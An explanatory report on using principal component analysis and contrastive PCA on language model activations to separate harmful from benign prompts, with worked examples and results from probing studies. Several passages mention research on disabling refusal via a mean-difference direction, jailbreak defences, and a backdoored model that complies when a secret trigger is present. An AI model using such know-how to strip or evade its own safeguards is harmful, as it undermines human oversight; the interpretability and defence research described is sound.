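# Contrastive PCA on language model activations and the choice of its contrast weight

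## Activations, principal components and measures of separation

Contrastive principal component analysis (cPCA) is a statistical method for finding directions along which one dataset varies a lot and a second, background dataset varies little. Researchers who study how language models work internally apply it to activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes while it processes text. *SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) compared models trained to refuse harmful requests with their pretrained versions, and used cPCA to look for directions that separate harmful prompts from benign ones. The result depends on the contrast weight, a number the user has to choose. Understanding that choice requires some linear algebra and a few ways of measuring how far apart two groups of points lie.

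### From prompts to a matrix

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token through its layers. Each layer adds something to that vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The activation at a given layer and token is the token's vector after that layer. The vector's length depends on the model. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, used four models whose vectors range in length from 1,024 to 3,072 numbers.

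Most work of this kind uses the activation at the last token of the prompt. These models process text from left to right, so only the activation at that token can depend on the whole prompt.

Each prompt yields one vector per layer. Stacking the vectors of n prompts at a given layer gives a matrix X with one row per prompt and one column per coordinate. Lee and colleagues used 500 harmful requests and 500 benign instructions, so each of their matrices has 1,000 rows. They matched the two groups by token count because activations also vary with prompt length.

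Centring subtracts each column's average from that column, so that the mean of the data lies at the origin. The covariance matrix of the centred data is C = X′X/(n − 1), where X′ is X with rows and columns exchanged. The diagonal entries of C are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. Projecting a prompt onto any direction v, a vector of length one, gives a single number, and the variance of these numbers over all prompts is v′Cv.

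### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the unit vector v that maximises v′Cv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that this v must satisfy Cv = λv, so it is an eigenvector of C, and that its eigenvalue λ equals the variance of the data along it. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the leading direction. Each later component maximises variance among directions at right angles to all earlier ones. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since v and −v describe the same line, so studies usually report the absolute size of a separation along it.

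If two-dimensional data form a tilted oval of points, the first principal component runs along the oval's long axis and the second along its short axis.

The rest of this section uses an example in which each activation has only two numbers, and half of the prompts are harmful and half benign. Within each group, the first number has a standard deviation of 3, the second has a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The harmful group's average is higher by 3 on the first number and by 2 on the second. On a plot, the groups form two wide, flat ovals, with the harmful one above and somewhat to the right of the benign one. The covariance matrix of all the points together has diagonal entries of 11.25 and 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1.5. Its leading eigenvector is about (0.99, 0.16), which is only nine degrees from the horizontal and accounts for 87% of the total variance.

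PCA does not use the labels that mark which points are harmful. It returns the direction of greatest spread, whatever causes the spread. Jolliffe and Cadima give the example of nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component carries 78.8% of the variance and amounts to overall size. The second carries 16.7% and reflects shape. The teeth fall into two groups mainly along this smaller component, and the groups probably belong to different animals.

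### Probes and held-out accuracy

When labels exist, a researcher can train a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts the label from activations. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation h, w·h + b, and converts it into a probability that the prompt is harmful. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term for image models in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

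A probe measures how easily a linear rule can extract a label, not whether the information is present. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block they measured, because the later layers had put the same information into a form that a weighted sum could use.

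A probe's accuracy on its training prompts means little when activations have thousands of coordinates. If there are no more points than coordinates, and the points lie in no special arrangement, some linear rule will perfectly fit any assignment of labels, even a random one. Alain and Bengio warn that probe measurements would be meaningless in that situation. Held-out accuracy avoids this problem because it is measured on prompts not used to train the probe. In five-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into fifths, trains the probe on four, tests it on the remaining one, and averages the accuracy over the five choices of test set.

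Many studies report the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, and it requires no threshold. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) explains that an AUC of 1.000 means a linear boundary separates the two groups without error.

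Held-out prompts normally come from the same collections as the training prompts, so a good score is limited evidence that the result will hold for prompts from other sources. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested harmful-request probes on an independent prompt set, where they flagged between 29% and 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful. A decision threshold set on one data set also failed to carry over to another.

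### The mean-difference direction and Cohen's d

The simplest way to obtain a direction from labels is to subtract the mean of the benign activations from the mean of the harmful ones. The result is the mean-difference direction. Researchers studying refusal also call it the refusal direction, or the Arditi direction after the first author of a 2024 paper that used it to disable refusal. The subtraction alone does not show that the direction represents refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) computed a harmfulness direction by the same subtraction and constructed a task in which steering a model along that direction and along the refusal direction led to opposite behaviours.

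The direction also depends on how the researcher extracts the activations. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) recovered a harmful-intent direction in 12 models with only 100 labelled examples per class. But at the same layer, the mean-difference direction from the last token was nearly perpendicular to the one from max-pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate over the tokens.

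Cohen's d expresses how well a given direction separates two groups. Project every prompt onto the direction, take the difference between the two groups' means, and divide by their pooled standard deviation:

d = (mean of harmful − mean of benign) / pooled standard deviation

For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Dividing the raw gap by it removes the units, which matters because activations differ greatly in scale between models. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found raw gaps from 3.1 in one model to 6,767 in another.

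If the two groups are equally large and normally distributed along the direction, with the same variance, d determines how accurately a threshold halfway between their means classifies prompts. The means are d standard deviations apart, so each is d/2 from the threshold. A prompt is classified correctly unless it lies more than d/2 standard deviations from its own group's mean towards the other group. The accuracy for each group is therefore Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 84% for a d of 2, 93% for a d of 3 and 98% for a d of 4. *Estimating Fisher discriminant error in a linear integrator model* derives the same expression by integrating the two error regions.

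This conversion is useful because the conventional labels for effect sizes can overstate how well two groups separate. A d of 0.8 is conventionally called "large", but Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, observe that it corresponds to classifying only 66% of individuals correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

### One direction and the whole activation

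A linear probe also gives a single direction, its weight vector w. Training uses the labels to set a weight for every coordinate, and it can give little weight to noisy coordinates or use one coordinate to cancel noise in another. The mean-difference direction does not account for noise, and principal components are computed without the labels.

For two normal groups with a common within-group covariance matrix Σ and a difference of means m, the best linear rule uses the direction Σ⁻¹m, known as Fisher's discriminant. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives its error rate as Φ(−Δ/2), where Δ is the square root of m′Σ⁻¹m. Δ is the d along Fisher's direction, and it is the largest d of any direction. The figures for the two-number example are below.

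| Direction in the example | Cohen's d | Accuracy of the midpoint rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leading principal component | 1.10 | 71% |
| Mean-difference direction | 1.41 | 76% |
| Second coordinate alone | 2.00 | 84% |
| Fisher's discriminant | 2.24 | 87% |

The mean-difference direction does worse than the second coordinate alone because it leans towards the first coordinate, where the gap between the means is wider but the noise is wider still. With thousands of coordinates, such differences can be much larger, and a probe's accuracy can be well above that of any direction chosen another way.

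Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros showed this in real models in their July 2026 study of self-harm posts. They took last-token activations at every layer of four instruction-tuned models. At each layer, they trained a logistic probe with five-fold cross-validation and computed Cohen's d along the mean-difference direction. The table gives their results at each model's best probe layer on the cleaner of two data sets, a balanced sample of 600 posts. The last column converts d to an AUC, which is Φ(d/√2) for a single direction under the normal assumptions above.

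| Model | Probe AUC | Cohen's d, mean-difference direction | AUC implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.923 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.952 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.972 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.969 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

Gemma's probe is nearly the best of the four, but its mean-difference direction separates the posts far less well than any other model's. On the second data set, 400 social media posts with subtler negative examples, Gemma again had the lowest d (0.71), and its probe had the highest AUC (0.817). Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros suggest that Gemma's signal is spread weakly over many dimensions, so that a probe can detect it but a single mean difference cannot.

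The two measures can also peak at different layers of the same model. In Llama 3.2-3B, d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 of 28, whereas the probe's AUC kept rising until layer 27, where d was 2.08. This evidence is weaker than the Gemma result because, with 300 posts in each group, the standard error of a d near 2 is about 0.1, so the fall from 2.20 to 2.08 could be noise. It still seems clear that d had stopped improving by the middle of the network, while the probe's AUC continued to rise.

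The comparison is also uneven because the probe scores are cross-validated, while Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros describe no held-out split for d. Scoring a mean-difference direction on the posts used to compute it overstates the separation, because the difference in means includes chance differences between the two samples. With 3,072 equally noisy, independent coordinates and 300 posts per group, two samples from the same population would show a d of about 4.5. The inflation is much smaller in real activations, whose variance is concentrated in far fewer directions. Any inflation works against the finding about Gemma, whose true d is probably lower than 1.18.

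A single direction can separate two groups about as well as a probe. Lee and colleagues fitted cPCA directions on one half of their prompts and measured d on the other half. For their four core models, d ranged from 2.71 to 3.23, which corresponds to accuracies between 91% and 95% under the midpoint formula. Their probes scored between 90% and 96%, within three percentage points of the formula's result for each model. This comparison is only a rough check, since the groups need not be normal and the two measurements may come from different layers. Still, it suggests that harmful and benign prompts, at least in these collections, differ strongly enough for one well-chosen direction to capture most of what a probe can use.

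Choosing that direction is difficult. We can use labels to score a candidate, but PCA ranks candidates by variance, and the directions in which activations vary most may not be related to harmfulness. Contrastive PCA is meant to discount the irrelevant variance by subtracting the variance in a background set, multiplied by a weight.

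## When ordinary principal components miss the difference

Here, PCA fails on harmful and benign prompts when Cohen's d between the two groups is close to zero along the leading component but large along some other direction. The full set of principal components is a rotation of the original coordinates, so a linear rule can separate the groups just as well after the rotation as before it. The difference disappears only when a researcher keeps just the first one or two components, as people usually do to get a plot or a single direction.

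### How a difference in means adds variance

Suppose that half of the prompts are harmful and half benign, and that within each group the activations scatter around the group's mean with the same covariance matrix W. Let δ be the harmful mean minus the benign mean. (These are the Σ and m of Fisher's discriminant.) The overall mean lies halfway between the two group means, so a harmful prompt sits at δ/2 plus its own scatter, and a benign prompt at −δ/2 plus its own scatter. When we square these deviations and average them, the scatter contributes W. The offsets contribute ¼δδ′, since δ/2 and −δ/2 have the same square, and the cross terms average to zero. The covariance matrix of all the prompts together is therefore

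C = W + ¼δδ′

Along a unit vector v, the variance is v′Wv + ¼(v′δ)². The first term is the variance within the groups, and the second is the variance added by the difference between their means. The separation along v is d = v′δ/√(v′Wv), so the total variance equals v′Wv × (1 + d²/4). Only the second factor depends on d. When d is 4, the total variance is five times the within-group variance, but a direction with no separation still ranks higher if its within-group variance is more than five times that of the separating direction.

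Suppose two groups of activations vary along two axes. The first axis reflects a nuisance variable, such as prompt length, and has a variance of 9 with no difference between the groups. On the second axis, each group has a variance of 1 and the group means are 4 apart.

| | Axis 1 (nuisance) | Axis 2 (harmfulness) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each group | 9 | 1 |
| Variance added by the difference in means | 0 | 4 |
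| Total variance | 9 | 5 |
| Cohen's d | 0 | 4 |
| Accuracy of the midpoint rule | 50% | 98% |

The first principal component is the nuisance axis, which accounts for 64% of the variance but does not separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The second component, the harmfulness axis, correctly separates 98% of the prompts. The harmfulness axis would become the first component only if the means were more than 5.66 apart, and at that distance the midpoint rule would already be right 99.8% of the time.

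The leading component misses the difference completely, as it does here, only if δ is at right angles to the nuisance. In the earlier example with the same W, the means differed on both numbers, so the leading component leaned slightly towards δ and reached a d of 1.10. Such partial separation is probably more common in real activations than no separation. If the scatter were equal in every direction, δ would be the leading direction given enough prompts, however small the difference in means.

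A language model's activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Prompts with the same label differ in topic, length and format, and a few coordinates of the residual stream can take much larger values than the rest. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before running PCA, which prevents a single huge coordinate from dominating the first component. This rescaling does little about a nuisance that moves hundreds of coordinates together, as topic probably does, and it gives no advantage to harmfulness. In the two-axis example, it leaves both axes with a variance of 1, so PCA favors neither.

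Activations vary along many directions, and only those with the most variance become the top components. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of human judgements about harm, includes a PCA of Qwen3-4B's activations on its prompts, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. The first 42 components explain 64% of the variance, and 119 are needed to explain 95%.

### A low rank, a spread-out difference and a rare class

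In the two-axis example, a single component captures the difference, but it ranks second. This is the mildest form of failure, because anyone with labels can find the difference by checking the later components one by one.

A difference can also be spread over several components, so that no single one shows it well. Lee and colleagues looked for the ordinary component closest to the mean-difference direction in each of their four core models. It was the first component in Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, the third in Llama-3.1 and the ninth in Mistral-v0.3. The cosine between the two directions was 0.64 in Gemma and about 0.3 in the other three models. Squaring the cosine gives the share of the mean-difference direction that lies along the component, which is 40% for Gemma and between 8% and 11% for the others. The rest lies along other components. In Llama, if no component has a larger share than the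 third, at least twelve are needed to make up the whole direction.

A difference spread across components may still be easy to recover from a few of them. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the leading components of a model's activations and varied the number kept from 4 to 64. For each property the probes predicted, accuracy at the best layer varied by no more than five percentage points. Four components were therefore nearly as useful as 64, though the first alone might not have been enough. This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' cosines, because a classifier needs only enough of the mean-difference direction to tell the groups apart.

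PCA can also miss a class when the data contain too few examples of it. If a fraction p of the prompts is harmful, the overall mean moves towards the larger group, and the factor ¼ in the formula becomes p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for equal groups, 0.09 when one prompt in ten is harmful and about 0.01 when one in a hundred is. If the nuisance axis in the example had a variance of 4 instead of 9, the harmfulness axis would come first with equal groups, because its total variance would be 5. With one harmful prompt in ten, that total would drop to 2.44 and the axis would come second, although d would still be 4.

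Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, observed this sort of failure in a backdoored model, which other researchers had trained to refuse malicious prompts unless a secret trigger string was present. They took 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and had GPT-4.1 write a benign prompt with similar syntax for each. For every prompt, they joined the activations from all layers, taken just before the model began its answer, into one vector. They then ran PCA on these 626 prompts together with harmful prompts that contained the trigger. The first two components separated the triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 of them, but not when there were only 10.

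The formula accounts for the size of the change. The triggered prompts made up a third of the data in the first case and 1.6% in the second, so p(1 − p) fell from 0.22 to 0.015, and the same difference in means added about one-fourteenth as much variance. The plots show only two components, so a lower-ranked component might still have picked out the 10 prompts. The experiment also concerns a trigger, not harmfulness. Studies of harmful prompts generally use groups of equal size, so rarity is not a problem for them, but it would be for PCA on ordinary user traffic, where harmful requests are a small minority.

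Zhong and Raghunathan also cite *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) as evidence about rare classes, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. *AxBench* tested methods for detecting 500 concepts in text and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are positive with the share of positive texts that are flagged. The F1 of PCA fell from 0.695 on balanced data to 0.038 when only about 1% of texts were positive. But the imbalance was in the evaluation data, not in the data used to fit the component. A rule that flags every text would score 0.67 on the balanced data and 0.02 on the imbalanced data. PCA was barely better than that rule in both cases, and most of the fall comes from F1's dependence on the share of positive texts.

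### Studies in which plain PCA separates the prompts

Several studies have found that the first two principal components do separate harmful from harmless requests to chat models. The best controlled is *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* by Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024). They generated 100 pairs of harmful and harmless questions. Every question began with "How to", and both questions in a pair used the same verb, as in disposing of evidence after a crime and disposing of recyclable materials. The harmful questions averaged 14.0 tokens and the harmless ones 13.8. For eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters, they plotted the first two components of the top-layer activations at the last token. A straight line fitted by logistic regression largely divided the harmful questions from the harmless ones.

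Zheng and colleagues also included in their PCA data each question preceded by three different safety prompts, instructions that tell the model to avoid harmful answers. These prompts add variance, so the two components had to capture the effect of the prompts as well as that of harmfulness. When they later used four components to predict refusal, the third and fourth received weights close to zero.

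Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, reached a similar result with different questions. They asked ChatGPT to rewrite 352 harmful questions as harmless ones while keeping most of the words and the sentence structure. They then ran PCA on middle-layer activations at the last token of the instruction in four chat models, and found that the harmful and harmless questions were linearly separable. As in Zheng and colleagues' study, the evidence is a set of plots, which don't measure how well the first component alone would classify new prompts.

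Matching the prompts makes these two results more convincing because a difference in length or sentence form can hardly explain the separation. But matching also removes variance from W, which helps δ reach the top of the ranking. Success on matched questions is therefore limited evidence about PCA on a varied collection of prompts.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, went further and relied on the first component alone. They pooled benign and harmful prompts, ran PCA at each layer of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and called the leading component the safety direction. This component captures the difference between the groups only where that difference outweighs all other variation, though they describe it as "the direction of maximum variance between benign and harmful prompts". Their plots do not settle whether it does, because they use t-SNE, which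 keeps neighbouring points together but does not preserve directions. Better but indirect evidence comes from their defence, which adds this component to the activations and made the models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). That would be surprising if the component reflected only topic or length.

Some other results described as PCA come from a different calculation. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version that takes pairs of one positive and one negative example, subtracts one activation from the other, and flips the sign of each difference at random. Without the flips, PCA's centring would remove the average difference, which is δ. In the two-axis example, pairing the prompts at random gives the differences a variance of 18 on both the nuisance axis (9 + 9) and the harmfulness axis (1 + 1 + 4²), so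 neither comes first. If the members of a pair share any of the nuisance, for instance because they have the same length, some of it cancels and the harmfulness axis comes first. Success with paired differences is therefore not evidence that PCA on pooled prompts would have worked.

### How far the premise of failure holds

A PCA plot can show a clear separation between harmful and benign prompts even if PCA has not found harmfulness, because researchers often take the two sets from different collections. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025), for instance, ran a two-component PCA on 100 benign prompts from AlpacaEval and 100 harmful ones from AdvBench and a second source. The collections differ in wording as well as in harmfulness, and δ contains both differences.

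In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured how much wording can matter to probes trained to tell malicious prompts from benign ones. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. When the benign training prompts came from Alpaca, the probes scored at least 99% on the original AdvBench prompts. In three models, they classified only 21% to 26% of the cleaned prompts as benign. After GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and nearly 100%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the malicious dataset. In PCA plots for three models, the malicious prompts also clustered with their cleaned versions.

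This appears to conflict with Ball and colleagues, who found that harmful questions separated from closely matched rewrites. The choice of data may explain the discrepancy. If all the prompts in the PCA have similar wording, harmfulness can appear in a leading component, but adding a second collection in another style introduces a large difference that may push harmfulness into a lower one. Some of the separation that researchers have reported for unmatched collections is probably due to style. Lee and colleagues also drew their harmful and benign prompts from different collections, and although they matched the two groups by token count, that does not remove differences in phrasing.

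Whether PCA finds the difference also depends on the model and the layer. *HSF* (2024) found that PCA distinguished harmful from benign queries much better in aligned models than in unaligned ones, and that WizardLM-30B-Uncensored lacked the separation. These models differ in more than their safety training, but the result is consistent with safety training increasing δ. Within a single model, δ also grows with depth. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) learned a harm direction at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured the cosine between it and the activations of harmful prompts. The cosine was near zero up to about layer 8, rose steadily through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones, so PCA at an early layer would have little difference to find.

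Harmfulness also seems an unusually favourable case for PCA. For the 500 concepts that Wu and colleagues tested in two Gemma models, the first component had an average AUC of 0.652, against 0.942 for the mean-difference direction. They fitted the component to texts that contained the concept, and found no significant difference when they used all the texts instead. They used the activations of every token, which contain much more irrelevant variation than last-token activations, so 0.652 probably understates what PCA could achieve on whole prompts, but the first component is still a poor guide to an arbitrary concept.

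PCA plots of harmful and benign prompts remain common in 2026. *Alignment of LRMs via Counter-Aligned Few-Shot Conversation Exposure* (2026) plots final-layer activations at the last token for 300 prompts of each kind to compare models before and after attacks. Such plots are reasonable for the middle and late layers of chat models, where the first two components usually show some separation between groups of equal size. The claim that PCA fails on harmful prompts is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is more credible for the first component alone, for early layers, for models without safety training and for prompts that vary widely in topic and form. The claim holds for some of Lee and colleagues' four models but not for others.

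Whether harmfulness is the first principal component depends on how much the prompts vary in other respects, so it can change with a different set of prompts. Ordinary PCA gives the researcher no way to specify which variation is unwanted. The background set in contrastive PCA is meant to provide a way to do this.

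## Contrastive PCA and the choice of background

Abid, Zhang and colleagues introduced cPCA in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) for data in which something uninteresting causes most of the variation. Their opening example is gene activity in cancer patients. PCA on the patients alone may return components that reflect sex and ethnicity instead of subtypes of the disease. Healthy people from the same population also vary by sex and ethnicity, but not by subtype. A direction along which the patients vary a lot and the healthy people vary little is therefore more likely to be related to the cancer. The patients are the target set and the healthy people are the background set. The same four researchers published a later version in *Nature Communications* in 2018.

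### The calculation

cPCA takes four steps:

1. Subtract the target set's mean from every target item, and the background set's mean from every background item.
2. Compute the covariance matrices of the two centred sets, C_target and C_background.
3. Choose a contrast weight α of zero or more, and form C = C_target − αC_background.
4. Take the eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues.

For a unit vector v, v′Cv is the target variance along v minus α times the background variance along v. The eigenvectors of C maximise this quantity just as ordinary principal components maximise variance. With α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA on the target set. Unlike a covariance matrix, C can have negative eigenvalues, for directions where the weighted background variance exceeds the target variance.

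cPCA uses only the covariance matrices of the two sets, so the sets can differ in size, and no target item needs a counterpart in the background. The method also needs no labels within the target set. Abid and colleagues stress that cPCA is meant to find patterns within the target set, not to distinguish target items from background items as a classifier would. This limits what it can do with harmful and benign prompts.

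### Digits on grass, mouse proteins and blood cells

In the first test in the 2017 preprint, Abid and colleagues superimposed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass to make 5,000 target images of 28 by 28 pixels. The background set was 5,000 other photographs of grass, without digits. The zeros and ones were hard to distinguish on a plot of the first two ordinary principal components, but cPCA with α = 2 produced two clusters, one for each digit. PCA put much of its weight on pixels at the far left of the image, where there is only grass, while cPCA put most of its weight on the centre, where the digit is.

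Photographs of bicycles or the sky worked about as well as photographs of grass. The background set therefore doesn't have to reproduce the unwanted variation exactly, as long as its covariance is similar enough.

The mouse data are closer to a real research problem. The target set held 270 samples, each with measurements of 77 proteins, from mice that had received shock therapy. Some of the mice had Down syndrome, but Abid and colleagues assumed the analyst did not know this. Ordinary PCA showed no clear groups. They then used 135 samples from control mice that had not received shocks as the background, and cPCA separated the target samples into two groups that mostly matched whether the mice had Down syndrome. If the control set had contained mice with and without Down syndrome, and they had differed as much as in the target set, the subtraction would have cancelled the difference that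 cPCA found.

In a third test, the target set combined bone marrow cells taken from a leukaemia patient before and after a transplant, and the background was cells from a healthy person. cPCA again separated the two groups better than PCA did. When Abid and colleagues added a second patient's cells, cPCA separated at least three of the four groups more strongly than PCA did, but the two patients' post-transplant cells still overlapped.

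These results are scatter plots, and separation was not measured on new data. For each data set other than the digits, an automatic procedure proposed three values of α, and the main text shows the plot for one of them. Abid and colleagues acknowledge that cPCA gives no test of statistical significance and that the patterns it finds need separate confirmation. The experiments do show that a suitable background can reveal a difference that is not visible in the first two components of ordinary PCA.

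### Backgrounds for harmful and benign prompts

Abid and colleagues advise choosing a background that contains the structure the user wants to remove. They suggest, for example, using a control group as the background for patients, a homogeneous group for a mixed one, and pre-treatment data for post-treatment data. All three backgrounds have counterparts in language model activations, and they produce different directions.

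The two-axis example from the previous section shows the differences. Within each group of prompts, the variance is 9 on the nuisance axis and 1 on the harmfulness axis, and the group means are 4 apart on the harmfulness axis. Half of the mixed prompts are harmful. The table gives the target variance minus the background variance on each axis, with α = 1.

| Target set | Background set | Nuisance axis | Harmfulness axis | Leading direction |
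|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts | None (ordinary PCA) | 9 | 5 | Nuisance |
| Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | 9 − 9 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 | None |
| Mixed prompts | Benign prompts | 9 − 9 = 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | Harmfulness |
| Mixed prompts, aligned model | Same prompts, base model with means 2 apart | 9 − 9 = 0 | 5 − 2 = 3 | Harmfulness |
| Mixed prompts, aligned model | Same prompts, base model with means 4 apart | 9 − 9 = 0 | 5 − 5 = 0 | None |

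### Harmful prompts against benign prompts

The most obvious choice, harmful prompts as the target and benign prompts as the background, does not find the difference between their means. Step 1 subtracts each set's own mean, and the difference δ goes with it. If both groups have the same covariance matrix W, then

C = W − αW = (1 − α)W

and δ appears nowhere. When α is 1, every direction is equally good. A smaller α gives the ordinary principal components within a group, and a larger one reverses their order, so that the leading direction is the one along which the prompts vary least.

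In real models the two covariance matrices differ. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* computed the first principal component of harmful prompts and of benign prompts separately. The angle between the two components ranged from 39 degrees in Llama-3.2 to 78 degrees in Qwen3.5. cPCA would therefore return a definite direction, along which harmful prompts are more spread out than benign ones. But the two groups can have the same mean along that direction, which would make Cohen's d zero.

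Such a direction might distinguish kinds of harmful request, much as Abid and colleagues hoped to distinguish subtypes of cancer. It might also reflect how the prompts were collected. Lee and colleagues took 200 of their 500 harmful prompts from AdvBench, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from BeaverTails. With these prompts as the target and benign ones as the background, the leading direction could simply separate one collection from another.

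Measuring both sets from a common origin can restore the difference in means, depending on the origin. If the origin is the midpoint between the group means, each group's average squared deviation gains ¼δδ′, and these terms cancel when α is 1. If the origin is the benign mean, only the harmful group gains a term, δδ′, and the leading direction is δ.

### A mixed set against benign prompts

With harmful and benign prompts together as the target, δ contributes to the target's variance before any subtraction. The previous section showed that for equal groups with a common covariance matrix, the mixed set's covariance is W + ¼δδ′. The benign background's covariance is W. At α = 1, the contrast is

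C = W + ¼δδ′ − W = ¼δδ′

This matrix has only one eigenvalue other than zero, ¼|δ|², and its eigenvector points along δ. cPCA therefore returns the mean-difference direction exactly.

cPCA requires less labelling than subtracting the two means does. The researcher needs to know that the background prompts are benign, but not which of the target prompts are harmful. If both groups were labelled, there would be little reason to use cPCA here, since subtracting the means is simpler. cPCA would be more useful when the background is a set of known benign prompts and the target is unlabelled user traffic.

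User traffic contains few harmful prompts, which was a problem for ordinary PCA. If a fraction p of the target is harmful, the contrast becomes p(1 − p)δδ′. This is smaller than before, but W has been subtracted, so in theory the leading direction is δ however small p is. In practice, the two estimates of W never cancel completely. Suppose the two-axis example has 1,000 target prompts and 500 separate benign prompts, with normally distributed activations. The difference between the two estimated nuisance variances then has a standard error of about 0.7. When one prompt in ten is harmful, the harmfulness axis has a contrast of 1.44, which usually stands out from this noise. When one in a hundred is harmful, the contrast is only 0.16 and is lost in it. With thousands of coordinates, some direction will show a much larger chance difference.

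Unequal spread is a second complication. When the harmful and benign groups have covariance matrices W_H and W_B, the contrast for equal groups is

C = ½(W_H − W_B) + ¼δδ′

In the example, the nuisance axis would rank first again if the variance along it were above 17 for the harmful prompts and 9 for the benign prompts. This could happen if the benign instructions were narrow in range and the harmful ones were varied.

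Some evidence supports subtracting benign variance. In the 12 models studied in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, the mean-difference direction was on average 82 degrees from the leading principal component of benign prompts. The squared cosine of that angle is 0.02, so penalising this component would remove a large source of irrelevant variance and leave nearly all of δ. The measurement used max-pooled activations, and last-token activations may behave differently.

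Even when everything cancels, contrastive PCA does no better than the mean-difference direction, which ignores noise, unlike Fisher's discriminant. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* uses Fisher's discriminant and reports an F1 score 0.5 to 0.8 higher than with the mean-difference direction. These figures are apparently in percentage points, so the gain would be small.

### An aligned model against its base model

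Lee and colleagues use an aligned model's activations on a mixed set of prompts as the target and the base model's activations on the same prompts as the background. Abid and colleagues suggest a similar use, comparing data from after a treatment with data from before it, but their preprint reports no experiment of this kind. Comparing the aligned and base models assumes that a given direction plays a similar role in both. This is plausible because the aligned model's training starts from the base model's weights, but it would make no sense for two unrelated models.

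Write W₁ and δ₁ for the aligned model's within-group covariance and difference of means, and W₀ and δ₀ for the base model's. With equal groups,

C = (W₁ − αW₀) + ¼(δ₁δ₁′ − αδ₀δ₀′)

The second bracket rewards separation in the aligned model and penalises separation that the base model already had. If training left the difference of means unchanged, the bracket equals (1 − α)δ₁δ₁′. This is zero at α = 1 and negative for α > 1, where cPCA penalises a direction for separating harmful from benign prompts, even if it separates them perfectly. If training scaled δ by a factor c > 1 without changing its direction, the bracket is positive only when α < c².

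Base models separate the prompts well. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compared base models, instruction-tuned models and versions with refusal removed. The AUC of the mean-difference direction differed by at most 0.029 among the three versions within a model family, and averaged 0.975 over all 12 models. Most of an aligned model's separation is therefore present before alignment. δ may still be longer after training, because the AUC depends on the gap relative to the spread, and both may have grown.

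Training can also rotate δ. Suppose that W₁ equals W₀, and that δ₁ and δ₀ have the same length and are an angle θ apart. At α = 1, the leading direction then lies in the plane of the two vectors, 45° − θ/2 from δ₁ on the side away from δ₀. The smaller θ is, the further this direction is from δ₁ and the more it separates the base model's groups. The same study measured θ between base and instruction-tuned models, from 17° in Qwen3.5 to 73° in Gemma-3. At 73°, cPCA would return a direction only 8.5° from the aligned model's mean difference. At 17°, the direction would be 36.5° away, and the base model's groups would still differ along it by 59% of the length of δ₀.

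The first bracket, W₁ − αW₀, does not necessarily relate to harmfulness. Lee and colleagues describe the difference between the two covariance matrices as isolating the contrast between checkpoints, but that contrast includes any change in variance. For instance, instruction training might make a model distinguish requests for code from requests for prose more sharply. In the table's fourth row, harmfulness leads by 3, but it would lose that lead if the aligned model's nuisance variance rose from 9 to above 12. The method computes the direction without labels, so the researcher has to check afterwards whether it separates harmful from benign prompts.

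These results for α = 1 also do not carry over directly to Lee and colleagues' experiments, which used α = 100.

### Methods with similar names

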